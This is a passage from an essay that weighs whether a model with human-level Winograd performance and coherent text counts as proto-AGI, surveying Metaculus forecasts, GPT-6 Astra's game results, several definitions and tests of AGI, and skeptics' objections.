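Mollick's list also names three different models, whereas Metaculus requires one system that passes everything. This matters less than it seems, because later models generally kept their predecessors' abilities. The Turing test is the weakest item in the count. If the five-minute study does not satisfy the administrators' ruling, the total is two out of four, with the adversarial Turing test and the game still unmet.

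### GPT-6 Astra and Montezuma's Revenge

Specialised programs could explore Montezuma's Revenge before Metaculus opened the question. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes one that found 22 of the game's 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them. It trained on far more than 100 hours of play and could not hold a conversation or take an exam.

The game remained an obstacle for general systems for years. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an account of trying games on Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer, found that the agent struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The writer considered the Metaculus question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 both showed surprising generality, and thought that the game and the unified-system rule kept it open. But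 GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate systems, and neither could do what the other did. Together they are close to the kind of bundle that the unified-system rule excludes.

The evidence about games changed quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on interactive games that players have to work out for themselves. The human baseline is the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle-solving ability. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This result bears directly on learning by acting, the ability that seemed most remote from a language model in 2020.

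An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze then had Astra play through the puzzle game Portal on its own. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the run took 3,336 tool calls (requests a model makes to operate other software), or about one every 26 seconds over 24 hours. At that pace, a system playing a game of timed jumps would need the game to pause between calls, or would have to plan a series of button presses in advance.

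Also in September 2026, a video showed Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge itself, though the person who ran it doubted whether the run met the question's detailed requirements. The system must see all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls. Pausing between moves may be acceptable, because the limit is on the "equivalent" of real-time play, which suggests counting hours of game time. Reading the game's memory would not be acceptable, because it is not visual input. It is harder to decide whether a model that has read walkthroughs should qualify. The wording does not forbid them, but the criterion requires a system that can "learn" the game, and a model that already has a map of the maze has much less to learn.

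Even after a flawless run, Astra would still have to pass the Turing test. OpenAI could also resolve the question by stating credibly that Astra meets all the criteria. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets that definition. His belief about AGI in general does not commit OpenAI to any claim about the criteria involving Loebner judges or Atari rooms. Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 October 2026.

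### A forecast that moved later while models improved

The forecast has swung widely. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. The median is the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The date moved later again from early 2025, which Mollick remarked on in March 2026, citing the writer Stefan Schubert. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), forecasters then expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

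The table sets the medians for this question beside those for a stricter companion question about "general AI".

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | Time until that date | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | 1–2 years | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 19 months | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | 22 months | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
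| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 months | – |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Part of the movement needs no change of opinion about AI. Each month that passes without a qualifying system removes the earliest dates from the forecast, and the median of what is left is later. In the simplest case, the chance of success is the same every month. If that chance is $\lambda$ and small, the median waiting time is

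$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

A median forecast 24 months away corresponds to a chance of about 2.9% a month that the criteria will be met. As long as that chance stays the same, the forecast date moves one month later every month. The forecasts from the end of October 2025 to June 2026 fit this pattern closely.

It does not explain the larger slip during 2025, when the companion question's date also moved later, by more than three years. Forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in general. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks changes in individual forecasters' predictions, names four people who also moved their dates later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of the people it followed, only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier across 2025. At least in hindsight, the forecasters were too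 cautious about the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the following 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all.

The first half of 2026 needs a different explanation. FutureSearch found that everyone who updated a prediction between January and April moved it earlier, and the companion question's median also moved slightly earlier between October and June. Only the date for the weaker system kept moving later. That would make sense if forecasters were increasingly unsure that anyone would stage a Loebner-style contest or a proper run of an old Atari game, and that the judges would accept the result. Developers gain very little from either, and better models do not automatically lead to a demonstration.

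Both dates then moved much earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog (2026), the companion median was still February 2033 on 4 September, the day after Astra's release. By 26 October it was November 2030, and the date for weakly general AI had come nine months closer, to September 2027. Astra's release and the game demonstrations are the obvious explanation, although the forecasts alone are not enough to separate their effect from that of other news.

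The lower quartile of Metaculus's October forecast was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This is possible because the official date is the day a qualifying system is first publicly described, not the day of the ruling. Forecasters thus saw about a one in four chance that such a system had already been announced.

### The stricter question and the neglected fine print

The companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), opened in August 2020. It kept the unified-system rule but replaced all four tests, including the Winograd test. The system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when given a suitable robot body. It also has to average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of interview-level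 programming problems on its first attempt. A model with only human-level Winograd performance and coherent generation would pass none of these tests, and even a far better text model would be unable to assemble the car.

In October 2025 the two medians were about six years apart, and a year later the gap was just over three. A reader looking up when "AGI" will arrive can therefore find quite different dates on the same day, depending on which Metaculus question they open.

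Critics have complained for years that people quote these dates without reading the criteria. The Decoder's headline is a fair example, since it turns four specific tests into "human-like AI". The commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog likewise took the companion median as a date for AGI and presumed that this included a superhuman programmer and self-improving AI, neither of which is among the criteria.

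It is harder to tell whether forecasters make the same mistake. They may not, since regular Metaculus users know that a question's wording can differ from its headline, and they are scored on the wording. But none of the five "key factors" that Metaculus displayed beside the question on 30 October 2025 mentioned the Loebner Prize, the SAT, Winograd schemas or Montezuma's Revenge. The two with the most votes were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. The others concerned reliable chains of agent actions, electricity and chip supply, and contracts for computing power.

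## Applying broader definitions and tests of general intelligence

One user chose the four Metaculus tests, and other definitions of general intelligence lead to different verdicts. Some place systems on a scale, so a model can count as an early form of AGI while still failing many tasks. Others depend on whether it can figure out an unfamiliar game or do paid work. Under each definition, we are judging a model that matches people on Winograd schemas and writes coherent text, and we can't assume it has any other ability.

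### DeepMind's levels

"Emerging AGI" is probably the closest thing to a formal definition of proto-AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in a classification of systems by performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

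| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

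Two of the narrow examples are connected to Winograd schemas. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, which followed typed instructions about toy blocks, and Alexa could not answer Etzioni's question about the trophy.

Morris and colleagues define a system's overall level as the minimum it reaches on most tasks. They judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated it Emerging AGI overall. They think Competent AGI best fits what most people have meant by "AGI".

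For every level above Emerging, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, which for Winograd schemas means fluent readers. A model that scores as well as the average reader is therefore roughly Competent at resolving pronouns, and it may well be Competent at writing too. Because these two language skills are a narrow set of tasks, the model is a Competent Narrow AI on this information alone. Morris and colleagues gave the language models of 2023 the same rating for essays and simple code. To count as Emerging AGI, the model would have to do many more tasks, though it could be much worse at each.

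A language model that meets the condition tends to have this breadth. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks and learn a new one from a few examples in its prompt. Whether that makes it Emerging AGI depends mostly on what counts as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT among the general systems even though its parameters did not change as people used it. They must therefore accept something weaker than lasting improvement from experience, which a model with fixed parameters cannot achieve. Following examples in the prompt might be enough. By that standard, GPT-3 has a good claim to be Emerging AGI, and so does the hypothetical model, as long as it is a general-purpose language model and not a program built for the two tests.

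Someone else could reasonably place the model at a different level, because Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark or pass mark. They expect that a system would need to perform a very high share of the tasks at a given level, but probably not all of them, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the classification also has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks. Showing that a system falls short of a level is much easier than showing that it reaches one, because it only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

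The split between narrow and general also does not specify how many tasks a language model must master before it stops being narrow. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the split for a similar reason. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they grade generality by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered, and their fourth level requires success in most domains of human cognition. The hypothetical model would fall well below that level.

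Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. A model that resolved pronouns by shortcuts would get the same credit on a Winograd test as one that used common sense. The shortcuts would count against it only where they failed, such as on reworded questions or other tasks, which is a good reason to require breadth.

### The score of a text-only model under *A Definition of AGI*

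*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels and argues that existing measures miss parts of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already tried to cover those parts and score breadth numerically. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

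Winograd schemas account for only 1 of the 100 points in this framework. A system earns that point, which is for sentence-level reading, if it reliably solves schemas like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a score above 85% on WinoGrande as a strong sign of that ability, a slightly lower threshold than Metaculus's 90%. Writing is worth 3 points, and a system earns them all if its essays score at least 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. The hypothetical model therefore earns about 4 points out of 100 for the two abilities that define it.

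Full marks for reading and writing would raise the model's score to 10. To earn them, the model would also have to count the letters in a word, answer questions about long documents and find the typos in a text of several pages.

A text-only model could score well above 10, because text-based tests can measure many of the other abilities. The table shows the most it could score in each domain, assuming it cannot see, hear, draw or remember anything between sessions. The other columns show the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave two real models.

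| Domain | Text-only maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7–8 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3–9 | 3 | 3 |
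| **Total** | **49–56** | **27** | **57** |

For speed, the lower total includes only the three points that GPT-4 earned, for reading, writing and arithmetic. The higher total adds six more speed tasks that have text versions, such as picking the larger of two numbers, and one reasoning point for a card-sorting test, if someone describes the cards in words. The model loses one point for general knowledge because it cannot recognise faces or songs, and two for reasoning because half of the pattern puzzles are pictures.

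Even the lower total is far more than the condition guarantees. To reach it, a model would have to solve competition mathematics and, without searching the web, give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of hard factual questions.

GPT-4 shows that a model can write well and understand sentences while lacking much of what the framework measures. Hendrycks and colleagues scored it as a model that could neither see nor hear, so it is quite close to the hypothetical one. It earned all 3 points for writing and 2 of the 3 for reading comprehension, apparently losing the third because it could not take in long documents. It earned no points for reasoning, and its total of 27 is about half of what a text-only model could get.

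GPT-5 scored 57, just above the maximum for a text-only model, which it could exceed only because it also handles images and sound. At least 12 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from those abilities. Both models are old, and a current one would presumably score higher.

These totals do not measure the distance to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to avoid guessing which matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be badly impaired. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory. In one test of it, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. This is very similar to our earlier test, in which a model had to write a sequel to Ana and Ruth's story a week later. A model can work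 around its lack of long-term memory by keeping everything in a very long prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is inefficient and fails for tasks that take days or weeks.

The framework has no name for a score below 100. By its standard, the hypothetical model is clearly not AGI, but anyone who wants to call a score of 27 or 49 "proto-AGI" has to choose their own threshold.

### Learning unfamiliar games

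ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test uses turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each action will do and plan ahead. People can solve all of the games.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the program that runs the model through a game and controls what it carries over from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

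Those are Astra's best results in each harness, from runs at different effort settings. At the maximum setting in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so a gap of 36 points remains. With no reasoning effort, they were 35.2% and 96.7%. The model and the games were the same, so the difference comes mostly from how much of its earlier thinking Astra could still use.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people playing a game do not lose their train of thought after every move, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how the human players worked.

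The spring 2026 scores are more informative about the hypothetical model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Both models wrote far better than GPT-3, so a model can comfortably meet the language condition and still make almost no progress in an unfamiliar game. Some of that failure may have been due to lost reasoning, given how much the harness mattered for Astra.

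The gap closed quickly once it began to narrow. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some other models still did very badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, which consists of static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly says that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but not the rest of human intelligence. This caution applies even more strongly to Winograd schemas, which cover a much smaller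 part of intelligence.

### Doing paid work

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a much broader test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nobody has run the whole test, but the Remote Labor Index covers part of it. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

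By October 2025, language models had been writing coherent text for years, and Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. If agents built on such models could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, a model with only human-level Winograd performance and coherent generation would fail Nilsson's test by a wide margin.

The later 41.3% is impressive, but it is not the share of jobs that AI can do, because freelance projects have a written brief and an end, whereas most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and keeping track of things for months. Nilsson's test also includes physical work, which the index leaves out. But the index is stricter than Nilsson's wording in one way, since a client might accept work that is slightly worse than a professional's, especially if it costs much less.

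Employment is also a disputed measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out of their definition, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activities have no clear economic value, and that legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of work. These obstacles do not affect the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether an agent can do a project, even if no one would hire it.

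### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In outline, a system would have to:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
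3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
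8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more of ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Four of the tasks appear in an earlier list of Marcus's, which Morris and colleagues discuss. The fifth task on that list, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a robot and is not among the ten.

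The hypothetical model has the best chance with the novel, the biographies and the legal briefs, although coherent prose can still contain invented facts and cases. Because it cannot watch a film or see a video game, only eight tasks remain, and it would have to succeed at all of them, including the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is reasonable at least for the three tasks that call for prize-winning work, since hardly any human could do even one of them. There are only seven other tasks, so a system must complete at least one of these three to reach the required eight. A system could therefore fail the Marcus and Brundage standard while doing everything that most educated people can do, so failing it is weak evidence about whether a model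 is proto-AGI.

### Easy questions and reliability

Other tests instead look for failures at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, about 58% of which include an image. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and only families in which at least three of four people had solved the original.

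The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times and calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family would all be right. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$ out of six, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

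Under this measure, a single mistake in a model's 24 answers to a family lowers its score for that family from 100% to 33%. The top five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

A model that was right 97% of the time, with random mistakes, would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

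The 86% does not show that these models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top models' single-try scores. They saw each question only once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right about a fifth of the time. People are probably more consistent than that, but the comparison does not support the idea that easy questions still separate the best models from humans overall.

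Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading an image, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and algorithms, while models showed the opposite pattern.

A text-only model could attempt only 57 of the 136 families, so its score could not exceed 42%. The text questions also test for a weakness that a high Winograd score might hide. In 8% of all wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle when a detail had changed. Levesque and colleagues paired their sentences to catch a similar mistake.

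*Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability rather than defining AGI, but several definitions of AGI depend on reliability. When two researchers argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because of their breadth, Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a model is not reliably correct.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Greg Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, later announced that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test. On 10 September 2026, AGI Society responded by comparing the public evidence about Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It concluded, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

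Many of the older tests require abilities far from language. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to earn a university degree by taking the same classes as human students. The hypothetical model has no body, so it would fail the Coffee Test. It has a better chance with the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. But the result would depend on how well the designers understood their model, and nobody can explain a large language model's output in much detail.

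AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test. It also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. The scores OpenAI did report were very uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

AGI Society also distinguishes Astra's abilities from the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems. In the same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer can check, so the discovery is not evidence of Astra's own ability.

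There is no accepted test for AGI, and the proposed criteria differ on where it begins. Still, by most of them, a model with only human-level Winograd performance and coherent generation is a long way from AGI. They differ more on whether such a model is an early form of AGI, because only the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues include a category for that.

| Criterion | What it demands beyond Winograd and generation | Verdict on the hypothetical model |
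|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | An unskilled person's ability on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Competent Narrow AI on the two abilities alone; Emerging AGI if it is as broad as GPT-3 |
| 100 points (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Mathematics, reasoning, lasting memory, vision, hearing and speed | Not AGI; about 4 points for the two abilities, and 49–56 at most in text |
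| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | Working out unfamiliar games without instructions | Very likely fails; a perfect score would not prove AGI anyway |
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs that people do for pay | Fails |
| Eight of the ten Marcus and Brundage tasks | Factual accuracy, large programs, checkable proofs and prize-winning work | Almost certainly fails |
| Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues) | Vision, and consistency across repeated tries and variants | 42% at most; a test of reliability, not of AGI |
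| Coffee Test | A robot body and practical skill in an unfamiliar place | Fails |

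## Weighing the objections of skeptics

Years before any program did well on Winograd schemas, several researchers warned the designers of the challenge that a program might succeed at it without understanding language.

### Warnings from before any program succeeded

Kocijan and colleagues reprint an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Ernest Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter liked Winograd's sentence about the councilmen but saw it as one type of example among thousands. He expected the challenge to attract "very smart engineering types" who would find clever tricks for this one kind of ambiguity without addressing the problem of understanding language.

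That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the Winograd challenge. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested making systems explain their answers, to guard against systems succeeding without common sense. Dan Weld argued at a 2015 workshop that researchers would game any narrow test without making real progress. In 2012, Craig Boutilier observed that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later, and asked whether success alone would convince the designers. His question was the most awkward of these objections because it applied regardless of how a program worked.

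Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, eventually concluded that all five critics "turned out to be correct" and that solving the schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning. Hovy's guess was almost exactly right, since Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he fine-tuned BERT to 72.5%.

The concession gives Hofstadter slightly too much credit. His forecast fits RoBERTa, which reached 90.1% after training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles, but not GPT-3, which came within one question of that score although OpenAI had trained it to predict text of every kind, not specifically to resolve pronouns. That is much closer to the "deeper and more general challenge" that Hofstadter thought a prize would never motivate anyone to tackle.

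The schemas' designers believed that a system with the knowledge to solve them would know a great deal more and could acquire the rest. GPT-3 did know a great deal more, but it could not keep acquiring knowledge because its parameters stayed fixed after training. A high Winograd score was therefore some evidence of broad knowledge in a general language model, but almost none in a system built only to solve the schemas.

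The proto-AGI hypothetical is Boutilier's question with coherent writing added. Skeptics who still answer no disagree about what is missing.

### Text without meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most general objection in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given, because it has access only to the words.

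"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable, impersonate one of them, and keep up small talk with the other. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't say anything useful because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

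The octopus argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about what meaning is. The prediction has not held up. Language models now give sensible answers to practical requests that nobody has put to them before, perhaps because they are trained on text from millions of people describing the same world, while the octopus saw messages from only two. The claim about meaning is compatible with any performance, so it can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. It also applies only to models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that connects words to the world, and many current models are trained on images too.

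In *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma*, the writer Freddie deBoer applies the objection to Winograd's sentence. He grants that ChatGPT passes the test "with flying colors" and that this is enough for many practical purposes. But a person relies on a theory of the world, including committees, permits and parades, to work out who "they" are. DeBoer argues that ChatGPT has nowhere to hold such a theory, only an impossibly complicated matrix of associations.

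He gives little evidence for this. He refers readers to an expert on a podcast and suggests they ask ChatGPT itself. That suggestion undermines his case, because if everything ChatGPT writes is association, so is its account of its own workings.

A reader commenting on the essay argues that ChatGPT gets the famous schema right because the answer was in its training data, and that it fails on new ones. In the commenter's example, a ball breaks a table because "it" was made of steel or of Styrofoam, and ChatGPT chose the ball both times. But WSC273 contains almost the same sentence, and the collection had been online for more than a decade. If ChatGPT passed Winograd tests by remembering published answers, it should have got this one right.

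OpenAI listed "world modeling failures" among GPT-2's weaknesses. Melanie Mitchell replied in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019) that the model had no world models at all. A person who reads that Susan got a flu shot can picture the waiting room and the needle, and knows that Susan probably does not live at the doctor's office. GPT-2, in contrast, generated a statement for Mitchell that boiling water turns it into iced water.

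Mitchell also considered that she might be wrong about what conversation requires. Speech recognition had become very accurate through statistics alone, so perhaps more layers and more data would produce a computer like the one on *Star Trek*, without understanding. "I would bet against this," she wrote. People can now talk with a computer at length about nearly anything. If models do this without understanding, Mitchell lost the bet. She won only if the models have some understanding or if developers did more than add layers and data. Developers also trained models with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear who won.

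The best evidence against deBoer's version comes from GPT-6 Astra, a model he could not have known about. While playing ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, it kept compact notes on the current level, the position and length of each mechanism, and what each control did. These notes are a theory of a very small world, and anyone can point to where it is stored. They are not evidence that ChatGPT had such a theory in 2023, let alone that every model with a high Winograd score has one.

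### No goals and no lasting memory

A bare language model does not decide to do anything, and it keeps no record of a conversation that is no longer in its prompt. Both facts apply to the hypothetical model, so the only dispute is over how much they matter.

Philosophy Bear partly agrees with the skeptics, and imagines a "Great Palm" that combines GPT-3's fluency with PaLM's ability to answer questions. In Philosophy Bear's view, this model would lack only continuous learning, because it could not keep the important parts of what it reads after training. Philosophy Bear would call it an AGI if it had that ability.

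One commenter doubted that lasting memory was even necessary, since a person with amnesia is presumably still generally intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who treats lasting memory as part of the definition of intelligence, but it is less helpful to someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do, because severe amnesia makes most jobs impossible. A person with amnesia has also usually had decades of ordinary learning first, including from their own actions. Another commenter thought longer prompts would largely solve the problem, because 50,000 tokens hold about as many words as someone could type in a day, though a prompt of that length would not cover a month's work.

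Other commenters thought the biggest gap was agency, because even in theory a text predictor does not choose what to do next. Someone replied that if people wrote to the model constantly, it would produce output constantly, and it would hardly matter that it wasn't acting unprompted. Someone answered that the Earth also responds constantly to what people do to it, and nobody calls the Earth intelligent.

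*Implications of GPT-2*, a 2019 forum thread, contains a better reply. Intelligent people wrote some of the text on the internet, and a model predicts their next words better if it can infer how intelligent they are. The same reasoning applies to goals. A model that predicts what a determined person would do next can produce a plan, and a program can carry it out. The goal then comes from the prompt, and the model pursues it only as long as the text continues to describe someone pursuing it.

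Developers have since built much of this into their products. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes Astra as designed to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications and to carry out multi-step tasks. Goals have proved fairly easy to add to a language model, while lasting memory is still a weak point. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to call the hypothetical model AGI, but a much weaker reason not to call it an early form of AGI, since an early form can lack parts that someone adds later.

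### Errors that no person would make

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. He treated the model as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that the mind learns everything from experience. GPT-2 had been given enormous amounts of data and computing power, but Marcus called what it had learned "superficial and unreliable". He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

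Scott Alexander later ran the same prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. The table shows six of the nine prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Later version of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 cookies |
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies | Three trophies |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | A few drops of beer are left | A third of a litre of water is left |
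| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home | The keys are in a tower in England | The keys are in the speaker's purse |
| Someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluent… | Creole | Greek |
| Someone who grew up in Trenton speaks fluent… | Spanish | Spanish |

Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strict one is. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had patched the famous ones, and found no sign that it had. He defended some of the remaining errors, arguing for example that Americans who say in English that they are fluent in a language rarely mean English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess for someone from Trenton, New Jersey. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a first language, GPT-3 wrote "English".

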